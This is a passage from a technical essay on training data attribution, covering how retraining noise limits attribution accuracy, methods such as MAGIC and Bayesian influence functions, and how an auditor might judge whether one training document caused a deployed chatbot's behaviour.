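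*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reviews conflicting experiments on whether starting parameters or data order matters more. Two groups found that starting parameters did, and a third found the opposite. Jordan also repeated the one-bit experiment and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with every random element removed, runs on a CPU matched exactly, but on a GPU the weights still diverged within 100 steps.

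It is also unclear at what point in training the runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that a tiny perturbation early in training reliably makes otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen turned the noise on at a chosen point and kept it on until the end. They found that delaying it until after the first 50 of 500 passes made little difference. These results are probably compatible, since continuing noise has many more chances to make runs diverge than a single perturbation does. Either way, repeating only the last part of a run probably understates the noise.

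How much the noise matters depends on the behaviour. Jordan trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Its test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, so by that measure the runs were nearly interchangeable. Single predictions were a different matter. One test image came out right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both came out right together in 21.83%, almost exactly the product of the two rates, and Jordan found errors on other images to be nearly independent too. Independent errors cancel in an average, which is why accuracy holds steady while individual answers flip. (The exceptions were unstable fine-tuning and test data unlike the training data, where whole runs turned out better or worse.)

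This favours global behaviours over local ones, because a behaviour averaged over thousands of inputs has much less retraining noise than a single answer. But an average hides a lot, as the cost of recourse showed, and the noise returns when we split the average into the narrower behaviours that a compact map needs.

### The error that no attribution can remove

Retraining noise limits how well any attribution can predict a model. Ilyas and Engstrom split an estimator's expected squared error into two parts, with the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ taken over the random elements of training:

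$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[f(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

This follows from writing the error as $\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]$ plus $\mathbb{E}[f] - f$ and squaring the sum. The cross term disappears because $\mathbb{E}[f] - f$ averages to zero. A better estimator can reduce the squared distance from the average outcome, which reaches zero if the estimator predicts that average exactly. The variance of $f$ is the same for every estimator, and Ilyas and Engstrom call it "unattributable" to data.

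Suppose that half of all training runs on a dataset end with a loss of 1 on a query and half with a loss of 3, and that without a certain training example the two losses are 1.2 and 3.2. The best prediction for the reduced dataset is the average, 2.2. It misses every run by 1, so its expected squared error is 1. An estimator that predicts 2.5 has an expected squared error of 1.09, of which only 0.09 is avoidable.

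The expected leave-one-out effect in this case is 0.2, but comparing one run with the example and one run without it gives −1.8, 0.2 or 2.2 by chance. The difference includes noise from both runs, so with $R$ independent runs on each dataset its standard error is $\sqrt{2/R}$. The effect reaches twice its standard error only at $R = 200$. Fixing the random elements removes the variance, but the attribution then applies to one particular run.

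### A test on every pair of images

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often a leave-one-out effect stands out from this noise. They treated the effect as a random variable and sampled it by retraining repeatedly. Their training sets were 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a small convolutional network 10 times on each of these sets, and 10 times on every version with one image left out. Keeping the last 5 checkpoints of each run gave them 50 models for each set and each version. They then examined every pairing of a training image with a test image, which came to 135,000 pairs for MNIST (900 test images) and 250,000 for CIFAR-10 (500 test images).

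For each pair they ran a t-test of the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the true average were zero, so a high value means that noise could easily account for what they saw. The mean p-values for the true leave-one-out effect, measured by retraining, were:

| What varied between runs | MNIST, three digits | CIFAR-10 |
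|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order | 0.025 | 0.487 |

(Other tables in the paper give 0.623 instead of 0.487.) At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the MNIST effects under varied batch order were significant on average. But pairs differed, and most of the experiments with convolutional networks had a few pairs with a stable effect. There were almost none with a vision transformer, which is a more complex architecture. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting an attribution only for stable pairs.

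They also found that stable scores don't guarantee a stable effect. On MNIST with varied starting parameters, one estimator, the cosine similarity between two gradients, had a mean p-value of 0.003, while the effect it was supposed to estimate had a mean p-value of 0.331. Someone who checked only whether the scores agreed between runs would have been too confident.

It is plausible that noise often obscures the effect of a single image, but p-values are a poor measure of noise because they also depend on the number of runs. With enough runs, any nonzero effect becomes significant, and Nguyen and colleagues saw stability rise as they included more checkpoints. A high p-value may therefore mean a lot of noise, a small effect or too few runs.

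The test also underestimates its standard error. With $T$ models on each side, it takes all $T^2$ differences between a model trained without the image and one trained with it, and divides their variance by $T^2$ as though the differences were independent. But 50 models on each side supply only 100 independent outcomes. If the loss has variance $\sigma^2$ between runs, the test uses a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/T^2}$, when the correct value for independent runs is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/T}$. At $T = 50$ this is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. In the case with losses of 1 and 3, the test would therefore report the effect of 0.2 as seven standard errors, when it is only one. With 10 models on each side, the test would report 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. Counting five checkpoints from one run as five separate models overstates the evidence even more.

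Taken alone, these mistakes would make the p-values too small. Yet some of the reported means are well above 0.5, and a valid test would average 0.5 even if no image had any effect. This is probably because Nguyen and colleagues used each set of starting parameters twice, once with the image and once without. Noise common to the two runs cancels in the average difference, but it still inflates the spread over all the pairings. Suppose that every run without the example in the case above ends exactly 0.2 higher than its partner with the example. The matched pairs then show the effect exactly, but the differences between mismatched pairs still range from −1.8 to 2.2. Because the errors bias the p-values in opposite directions, we cannot use them to determine what share of pairs is stable.

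Later work also treats influence as a random quantity. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the shuffling of the data changed. It proposes instead comparing two distributions of gradient products, one from the full training data and one from the data without the example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data, and finds examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose half of the training runs end with a loss of 1 and half with a loss of 3. If removing an example made every run end with a loss of 2, its expected effect would be zero even though the loss had changed in every run.

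### Noise compared with signal

More runs make a p-value smaller, but they only make the estimate of a variance ratio more precise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random halves of three datasets. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 40 runs on each of 300 halves. They also fine-tuned two language models, BERT on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2, with 20 runs on each of 400 halves per dataset.

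The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ is the variance due to retraining noise divided by the variance due to changes in the data. Its median over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. The choice of data accounts for $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the variance between models, and retraining noise accounts for the rest. At the median ratios, the data's share is only 23% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% on QNLI and 72% on WikiText-2.

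BERT and GPT-2 each started every run from the same pretrained checkpoint, so these figures exclude noise from pretraining. For GPT-2, the seeds changed only data order and dropout. The ratio could be much higher for language models trained from scratch, so the figures do not show that language models train more steadily than image classifiers.

The ratios also describe a large change, the replacement of one random half of the data by another. A rough calculation connects them to single examples. Suppose that each of $n$ examples adds its own effect, of typical (root-mean-square) size $\tau$, whatever the others do. Including each with probability one half gives the behaviour a variance of about $n\tau^2/4$, which is $\sigma_F^2$. Comparing $R$ runs with an example to $R$ runs without it gives a difference whose variance is $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. For a typical effect to be twice its standard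 error we need $\tau^2 = 8\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$, and solving for the number of runs gives

$$R = 2n\lambda$$

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is about 343,000 runs with the image and as many without it. For the 4,656 chunks of text in the GPT-2 experiment, it is about 3,600. Real effects do not simply add up, and some examples have much larger effects than the typical one, which would fit the few stable pairs that Nguyen and colleagues found. Still, the estimate suggests that leaving out an ordinary CIFAR-10 image is an impractical way to measure its expected effect, even though the effect of changing half the data is measurable. Datamodels work better because each run on a random subset provides information about every example.

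### How noise lowers the Linear Datamodeling Score

Retraining noise also distorts the LDS, because the LDS compares an estimator's predictions with values from retrained models. Let $F(S)$ be the average behaviour over all possible runs on a subset $S$, and let $G(S)$ be the estimator's prediction. In practice, one can measure only the mean of $R$ runs, $\bar f_R(S)$, which equals $F(S)$ plus some remaining noise.

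The noise averages to zero on every subset and is unrelated to the prediction, so the covariance between prediction and measurement is the same as it would be without noise. The variance of the measurement, however, rises from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. Writing $\rho$ for the noise-free correlation and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(G, \bar f_R) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

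Statisticians call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. A perfect predictor has $\rho = 1$, but its measured correlation would be lower:

| Dataset and model | Ratio $\lambda$ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | >0.99 |

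These are Pearson correlations. The LDS uses rank correlation, which is slightly lower if both quantities are normally distributed. For example, it is 0.46 when the Pearson correlation is 0.48.

A low LDS can therefore reflect estimator error, noise between training runs, or both. On a typical CIFAR-10 query, a measured correlation of 0.40 against the mean of five runs corresponds to a noise-free correlation of about 0.52. On QNLI, the same score would fall short of 1 almost entirely because of estimator error. Differences in scores across datasets, or across papers that averaged different numbers of runs, may reflect noise rather than the quality of the estimators.

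Averaging more runs per subset reduces the noise, but on a fixed budget it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. For example, three subsets with two runs each might give measured values of 0 and 4, 3 and 7, and 6 and 10. If an estimator predicts 1, 3 and 2 for these subsets, its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the run averages of 2, 5 and 8.

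The correction begins by estimating the noise variance of one run from the variance within each subset, which is 8 in all three. The noise variance of a mean of two runs is half that, 4. The three means have a variance of 9, so subtracting 4 leaves 5 as the variance due to the data. The covariance between means and predictions is 1.5 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1, so the corrected correlation is $1.5/\sqrt5$, or 0.67. Vary and colleagues convert this to a rank correlation with the formula $\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, which holds for normally distributed quantities and was accurate to within about 0.006 on average in their tests.

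The method needs at least two runs per subset, since spread can't be estimated from a single run. Real applications need many more than three subsets. With too few, the estimated noise can exceed the total variance, in which case the basic algorithm returns zero.

Evaluations commonly average five runs per subset. Vary and colleagues used a correction to reproduce those five-run scores from two runs per subset, with the same accuracy and 2 to 5 times fewer training runs in total. The gain is larger when estimating the noise-free score. On CIFAR-10, averaging 20 runs without the correction still left a bias, which the correction greatly reduced with only two runs.

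An estimator's own scores are also noisy, because they depend on the particular trained model used to compute them. Averaging the scores over several models helps, and the same algebra gives the size of the improvement. In most of their experiments, Vary and colleagues could forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from two members, though the noisiest version of TRAK needed five.

Even an estimator with a corrected score of 1 would predict only the average over runs. On the median CIFAR-10 query, it would leave 77% of the variance between individual models unexplained.

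### Findings from one finished model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, observes that most of this work treats a trained model as static. Researchers look for structure in one finished model and usually cannot tell whether that structure came from the data or the random seed.

Suppose a developer has one CIFAR-10 classifier, and it happens to be among the 36.2% that recognise Jordan's image. An attribution method will produce a ranked list of training images behind the correct answer, and the list may look no different from one for an image that every run gets right. Without other runs, the developer can't tell whether the correct answer is consistent across runs or an accident of this one. Even three more models would help. If an image has a success rate of 36.2%, all three will recognise it less than 5% of the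 time, so three successes would be fair evidence that the success rate is higher.

The same problem affects summaries that cover many behaviours. InfEmbed's clusters of mistakes, for example, come from one trained model, and we can't tell from that model alone which clusters would reappear after retraining.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour, and so should study training over time and across runs. They accept that it is also useful to know why the model gave a certain output. Researchers who average over seeds have implicitly decided that seed-specific details are noise. Biderman and colleagues want them to make that decision deliberately and then test it.

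Studies of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task inside a network, have found that the broad mechanism tends to recur across checkpoints and model sizes while the particular neurons in it change. A claim about neuron 347 would then be too detailed to hold across models, even if it were accurate for one. In other experiments, even the broad mechanism varied between runs. Neurons that respond to only one class of image once looked like a promising way to interpret a network. Later experiments found that such neurons harm performance, and a study of training found that they formed early and remained.

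Watching training can also provide evidence about causes. Researchers noticed that language models form an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly. By changing when it formed, they confirmed that it causes a later jump in grammatical ability. This test can't be done on a finished model, which already has both the representation and the ability.

Data order directly affects attribution scores. Biderman and colleagues note that data seen later in training has a larger influence on the model. An example's score therefore depends partly on its position in the shuffle, and a list of top examples from one run may favour those that came late.

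Deliberate choices in training can mislead researchers in a similar way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes tests of four interpretability methods on 61 models trained to have a known quirk. Changing how the training data was generated substantially changed how well the four methods worked, even when the quirk, its strength and the training method stayed the same. A method may therefore succeed on one such model because of how that model's training data was generated.

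One objection Biderman and colleagues discuss is that training is too complex and too random for any useful theory. They answer that physics and genetics use statistics to handle random processes, and that scaling laws already predict a model's loss from its size and training compute. This is convincing for loss, but loss is an average over a lot of text, so errors on individual items can cancel, as they did in Jordan's accuracy figures. The argument is less convincing for predicting a single answer. Biderman and colleagues also discuss the objection that safety work cannot wait for deeper understanding. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, and hope that a science of training would eventually supply better ones.

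The harder objection is that retraining is expensive, and most models have been trained with only one seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) responds that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and suggests starting with the open model families Pythia and OLMo 2. That is reasonable for research, but it does not help someone who must explain a large commercial model that its maker trained once. Repeating only the fine-tuning is cheaper, but it leaves out any noise that arose in pretraining.

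People who use a deployed model may care only about that model, not the ones that other random seeds would have produced. If it has a dangerous behavior, a finding about that model is enough to act on, whether or not another seed would have produced the same behavior. The finding is not enough for a developer who wants to remove the behavior by editing the data. Retraining on the edited data also changes all the random elements of training, so if the behavior disappears, a single run cannot show whether the edit was responsible.

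## Which model is being explained

The different needs of users and developers are the basis of an argument that training data cannot fully explain any particular trained model.

### What the data leave open

The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation of a trained model must hold of that model, including whatever sets it apart from the other models that the same training procedure could have produced.
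2. A dataset and a training procedure fix only a distribution over models, and chance picks one of them.
3. Something that two models have in common cannot explain a difference between them.

It follows that training data alone cannot explain what is peculiar to one run.

Retraining on the same data produces different models, which is good evidence that the data determines only a distribution over models. Fixing the random elements of training removes this variation, but the explanation then depends on those elements as well as the data.

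The premise about differences still allows that training data shared by every run caused a behaviour. If two people have smoked a pack a day for thirty years and only one has lung cancer, smoking cannot explain the difference between them, but it may well have caused the cancer. Similarly, a document in the training data of every run cannot explain why a behaviour appeared in this run and not in another, but it may still have been necessary for the behaviour to appear in this run. The data may also explain why the behaviour appears in 30% of runs rather than 3%.

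One can also explain the training procedure instead of one particular model. Researchers have in effect proposed four targets for attribution, and a score that is right for one can be wrong for another. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says a major lesson of recent work is to separate the target from the approximation used to estimate it.

### Expected attribution

Expected attribution replaces the behaviour $f(\mathbf{w})$ with its average over training runs, $\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]$. It estimates how much the behaviour would change on average if we trained many new models on the altered data. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that earlier attribution methods could estimate only this kind of average change, which describes the learning algorithm rather than any particular model it has produced.

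Some methods compute attribution scores without the finished model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) considers taking gradients from a randomly initialised network with the same configuration, or from the public checkpoint that a developer later fine-tuned. This breaks the assumptions behind influence functions, but the gradients may still point in directions that reduce the loss. Such scores might be informative about the training procedure, though they cannot reflect anything peculiar to one finished run.

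Expected attribution suits a developer who will train again, since the next model will be a new draw from the distribution. Computing it takes several training runs, or at least several sets of scores to average. The average may not describe any actual model, however. In the earlier example, where runs end with a loss of 1 or 3, no run has the average loss of 2.

### Single-model attribution

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initialisation, the data order and every other random element. Single-model attribution then concerns how this specific model would have behaved if its training data alone had been different.

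The conclusion of the argument still stands, because a single-model attribution explains a model by its data given one set of random choices. A small case shows how much those choices can matter. Let a one-parameter model start at 0 and see the numbers 2, 4 and 9 once each, moving halfway towards each number in turn. It goes to 1, then to 2.5, and ends at 5.75. In the order 9, 4, 2 it would end at 3.125. Leaving out one number, with the order of the others unchanged, has these effects on the final value:

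| Number left out | Order 2, 4, 9 | Order 9, 4, 2 | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | +1.125 | +0.50 |
| 4 | −0.75 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| 9 | −3.25 | −1.125 | −2.125 |

If the 2 comes first, it moves the parameter up from 0 and slightly raises the final value, but if it comes last, it lowers the final value. The expected attribution of the 2 has the wrong sign for the model that ended at 5.75.

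#### Working backwards through training

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates such effects for real networks without retraining. It treats training as a chain of states. The state $\mathbf{s}_t$ holds the parameters at step $t$ and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. An update rule $h_t$ turns each state into the next, using the weighted gradients of the examples in the current batch $B_t$:

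$$\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = h_t(\mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{g}_t), \qquad \mathbf{g}_t = \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\mathbf{s}_t)$$

The calculation starts at the end of training and keeps track of $\boldsymbol\Delta_t$, the rate at which the final behaviour would change if something nudged the state at step $t$. At the last state this is simply the gradient of the behaviour, $\boldsymbol\Delta_T = \nabla\phi(\mathbf{s}_T)$. For each earlier step, MAGIC computes two derivatives of the same quantity:

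$$\boldsymbol\beta_t = \nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\big(h_t^\top \boldsymbol\Delta_{t+1}\big), \qquad \boldsymbol\Delta_t = \nabla_{\mathbf{s}_t}\big(h_t^\top \boldsymbol\Delta_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol\beta_t$ is the part of the data weights' effect that comes from step $t$, and $\boldsymbol\Delta_t$ carries the calculation back one more step. The $\boldsymbol\beta_t$ sum to the exact influence function for this run.

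In the order 2, 4, 9, the last step moved the parameter by 3.25 towards the 9, so the slope for the 9 is 3.25. That step also halved the effect of all earlier steps, so $\Delta$ drops from 1 to 0.5. The step on the 4 moved the parameter by 1.5, which gives a slope of 0.75. $\Delta$ then halves again, and the slope for the 2 is 0.25. The predicted effect of removing an example is the negative of its slope, which matches the first column of the table exactly because each number appears in only one step and the updates are linear. Even so, the slopes predict a change of −4.25 for leaving out all three numbers, when the true change is −5.75.

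The underlying algorithm, REPLAY, keeps only a few checkpoints to avoid storing every intermediate state. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, describes REPLAY as recovering a missing state by rerunning training from the most recent earlier checkpoint. For a training run of $T$ steps, REPLAY computes about $T + T\log T$ steps in total and needs memory for about $\log T$ states.

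#### Accuracy and cost

MAGIC's high LDS figures are for single-model attribution with 1% of the data removed. It scored 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the best existing method scored 0.25, and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, where existing methods were near chance. MAGIC also got the size of the changes roughly right, while TRAK and EK-FAC, the two methods it was compared with, gave values of the wrong order of magnitude.

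Part of the gap in LDS probably comes from the choice of target. An estimator that perfectly predicted the average over seeds would still miss whatever was specific to the run being tested, so 0.25 may understate how well the older methods do at expected attribution. The Gemma experiment also covers only fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, so it doesn't show how pretraining data affected the model. On every task, accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20%.

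MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each behaviour, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, which hardly affects the other two methods. MAGIC would take about 2,500 hours to compute an attribution matrix for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

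A behaviour that is already an average, such as the mean loss over those images, needs only one pass. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can also compute the scores for any weighted mixture of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that measure a limited number of mixtures and estimate every query's scores from them. MAGE chooses mixtures that recover the score matrix as a whole, where queries with large scores dominate, while SPELL gives queries equal weight. In tests on ResNet-9 and a 92-million-parameter language model, each outperformed the available alternatives at its own task.

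The best possible mixtures correspond to the principal components of the matrix. Chen and colleagues show that for these mixtures, a query's LDS is roughly the square root of the share of its squared scores that they capture, provided that MAGIC's predictions are accurate. Capturing half of the squared scores would give an LDS of about 0.7, but may take many passes. Datamodel scores for CIFAR-10 needed 500 components to reach half of the variation, although those scores average over runs, and the matrix for one run could be simpler or more complicated.

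#### What changes with the run

Averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over many seeds would give perfect expected attribution, but knowing the average perfectly would not be enough to predict a single run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much individual runs differ, using language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic of four kinds: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code traces. The behaviour to be explained was the loss on problems that require adding first and then multiplying, an order that the training data never contained.

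MAGIC failed on a full run of the 86-million-parameter model. The backward quantities grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores had overflowed after 30,518 steps. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets per seed. Attribution worked far better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model and attributed only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for all four checkpoints and at least 0.99 for three. But these scores explain only the effect of 100 steps of data on an existing model.

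They then scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The rank correlations between the resulting lists ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block's rank in one list barely predicted its rank in another. Results for the four kinds of arithmetic were more consistent. Worked examples and isolated facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and this pattern recurred across runs.

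Lee and colleagues also removed whole kinds of data and continued training for eight epochs, with three seeds for each condition. The models solved 148 of 200 test problems after random removal, 126 after removal of isolated facts, and none after removal of worked examples. The result for worked examples is hard to interpret because they have the same format as the test problems. Most of the short stretches also used only one seed. The evidence is therefore thin, but it suggests that a ranking of individual texts explains one run, while a statement about kinds of text can hold for many. That is encouraging for a global explanation, which has to group the data anyway.

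### Distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the randomness part of what they explain. They compare the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs with the distribution after removing an example:

$$\text{DistInf}(z_k) = D\big(\text{outcomes with } z_k\ \big\|\ \text{outcomes without } z_k\big)$$

The user chooses the measure of difference, $D$. If $D$ is the difference in means, the result is expected attribution. Other choices are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. If removing an example changes losses of 1 and 3 to 2 and 2, the mean stays the same, but the variance falls from 1 to 0 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.

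In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted the average modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. On MNIST, they predicted which images' removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could use such results to make training more repeatable. A method would not score higher on the LDS for finding those images, because the LDS compares means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS for other features of the distribution.

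To estimate these effects without retraining on every altered dataset, one trains several models on the full data, approximates the parameters each would have reached without the example, and compares the two sets of models. Differentiating through each training run gives the shift in parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, after long training, this shift approaches the one given by the ordinary influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles in a local minimum, but not that the loss is convex. On a small regression dataset, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

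They also defend influence functions against the criticism of failing to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a single retrained model will usually be far from the prediction even if the prediction is right for the distribution. This defence is sound for a developer interested in future runs, but it is less useful to the owner of one model, because the distributions with and without the example do not determine where this particular run would have ended without it.

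The cost is several full training runs, plus whatever error the estimated shifts contain. The demonstrations so far use small networks.

### Final-model-only attribution

Outsiders who download a model can rarely repeat its training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that access determines what one can explain. Someone with the training algorithm can study how it responds to data, and someone with checkpoints can study one training run. When only the final parameters and the training data are available, they see no clear way to measure what an example contributed during training, so they instead ask how sensitive the final model is to that example.

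Their standard for measuring this is further training. Starting from the final parameters $\theta^f$, one trains a little longer on the full data $\mathcal{D}$, and separately on the data without example $i$, and compares the behaviour:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\phi(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D}_{-i},\xi)) - \phi(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(\mathcal{D},\xi))\big]$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in parameters from the extra training. The full-data term is necessary because training stops before most networks reach a minimum, so extra training would change them even if no data were removed. The average is over only the random elements $\xi$ of the extra training, with the starting model held fixed.

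Sensitivity and contribution can have opposite signs. The one-parameter model that was trained on 2, 4 and 9 in that order ended at 5.75. One more step on the summed loss, with step size 0.1, would bring it to 5.525 with all three numbers and to 5.90 without the 2, so its sensitivity to leaving out the 2 is +0.375. But if the 2 had been missing from the original run, the model would have ended 0.25 lower.

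Wei and colleagues averaged the results of further training over 100 seeds and measured how closely various estimators matched them. Plain gradient similarity often matched well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence-function methods were steadier but never matched as closely as gradient similarity did at its best. Agreement was much lower for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a text classifier than for models of tabular data. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

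Testing 50 CIFAR-10 training images with 100 seeds each took 5,000 rounds of further training, so this standard is mainly useful for checking methods that need less compute. The right amount of further training is also an open question. The setting still requires the training data, which many makers of downloadable models do not release.

Bayesian influence functions also start from the finished parameters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many slightly different models around the final one. They do this by continuing to train with added noise while a penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulls the parameters back. The score is a negative covariance across these samples:

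$$\text{BIF}_\gamma(z_i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}_\gamma\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\ \phi(\theta)\big)$$

When the behaviour is the loss on a query, the method looks at how nearby models perform. If those that do worse on a training example also tend to do worse on the query, then giving that example more weight should lower the query's loss. The calculation needs no Hessian and has been run on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

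What the method explains depends on its settings. For a model fitted exactly to 2, 4 and 9, the score of the 9 is 1.33 without the penalty, the same as the ordinary influence function gives, and 0.67 with $\gamma = 3$. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ and the amount of noise are part of the definition of the target and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose them. As with further training, the scores don't depend on how the model reached its parameters, so if two runs arrived at the same parameters by different routes, each training example would have the same score in both.

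### One document and forty training runs

Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug that regulators have withdrawn, and one document in its training data praises that drug. The developer trains 20 models with the document and 20 without it. The drug is recommended by 6 of the models trained with the document and 2 of those trained without it. An auditor has to report on one deployed model, which was trained with the document and recommends the drug.

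If we treat the two rates, 0.30 and 0.10, as exact, the expected effect of the document is 0.20. Distributional attribution adds nothing to this, because the rate fully determines the distribution of a behaviour that is either present or absent. Real auditors could not treat the rates as exact. If the document made no difference and 8 of the 40 models showed the behaviour, a random split would still put at least 6 of those 8 in the same group about 24% of the time.

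But 0.20 is not the probability that the document was responsible in the deployed model. *The Probability of Causation* (2017), which deals with evidence in court, separates the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Whether aspirin would help a person with a headache is a question about the effects of a cause, while whether the aspirin she took cured her is a question about the cause of an effect. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains that courts usually settle questions of the second kind with a "but for" test, under which the exposure caused the outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

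Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the corresponding probability the probability of necessity, PN. It is the chance that the behaviour would have been absent without the document, given that both were in fact present. Let $p_1$ be the rate with the document and $p_0$ the lower rate without it. If nothing else differs systematically between the two groups, as in this experiment, then

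$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

which puts PN between 2/3 and 1.

The range is easy to see if both groups used the same 20 seeds. The rates leave open how many seeds show the behaviour both with and without the document:

| Seeds with the behaviour both ways | Only with the document | Only without it | Neither way | Share of the 6 that removal would have prevented |
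|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 4/6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6/6 |

All three rows agree with the observed rates and with an average effect of 0.20. Running more models would make the rates more certain but would not narrow the range. The range narrows to exactly 2/3 if we assume that the document never prevents the behaviour. That assumption may fail even for a document praising the drug, because training is unstable and removing any text might cause the behaviour in a run that would not otherwise have shown it.

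Even the lower bound meets the usual civil standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk, which guarantees a PN above one half, and here the document triples the risk.

A developer can test whether a behaviour of the deployed model depended on a particular training document by training the model again with the same seed but without that document. If the behaviour disappears, the document passes the "but for" test for that run. This comes close to observing the same patient with and without a drug, which a doctor can never do. The rerun requires the original set-up and exactly repeatable arithmetic, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help.

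The rerun can also implicate irrelevant documents. Suppose training is so unstable that removing any text amounts to a fresh draw. Removing the document praising the drug would then make the behaviour disappear with probability 0.90, but removing an irrelevant recipe, which leaves the rate at 0.30, would make it disappear with probability 0.70. Nearly every document in the training data would pass the "but for" test more often than not. An auditor therefore needs a control, such as reruns that leave out random documents of similar length. If the behaviour persists in those reruns and disappears only without the document praising the drug, there is strong evidence that the document caused it.

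The number to report depends on what the auditor has to decide:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the document make the difference in the deployed model? | Probability between 2/3 and 1 |
| How likely is a newly trained model to show the behaviour without the document? | 0.10 |
| How much does leaving the document out lower the rate across future models? | 0.20 |
| What would further training without the document do to the deployed model? | The 40 runs do not settle this |

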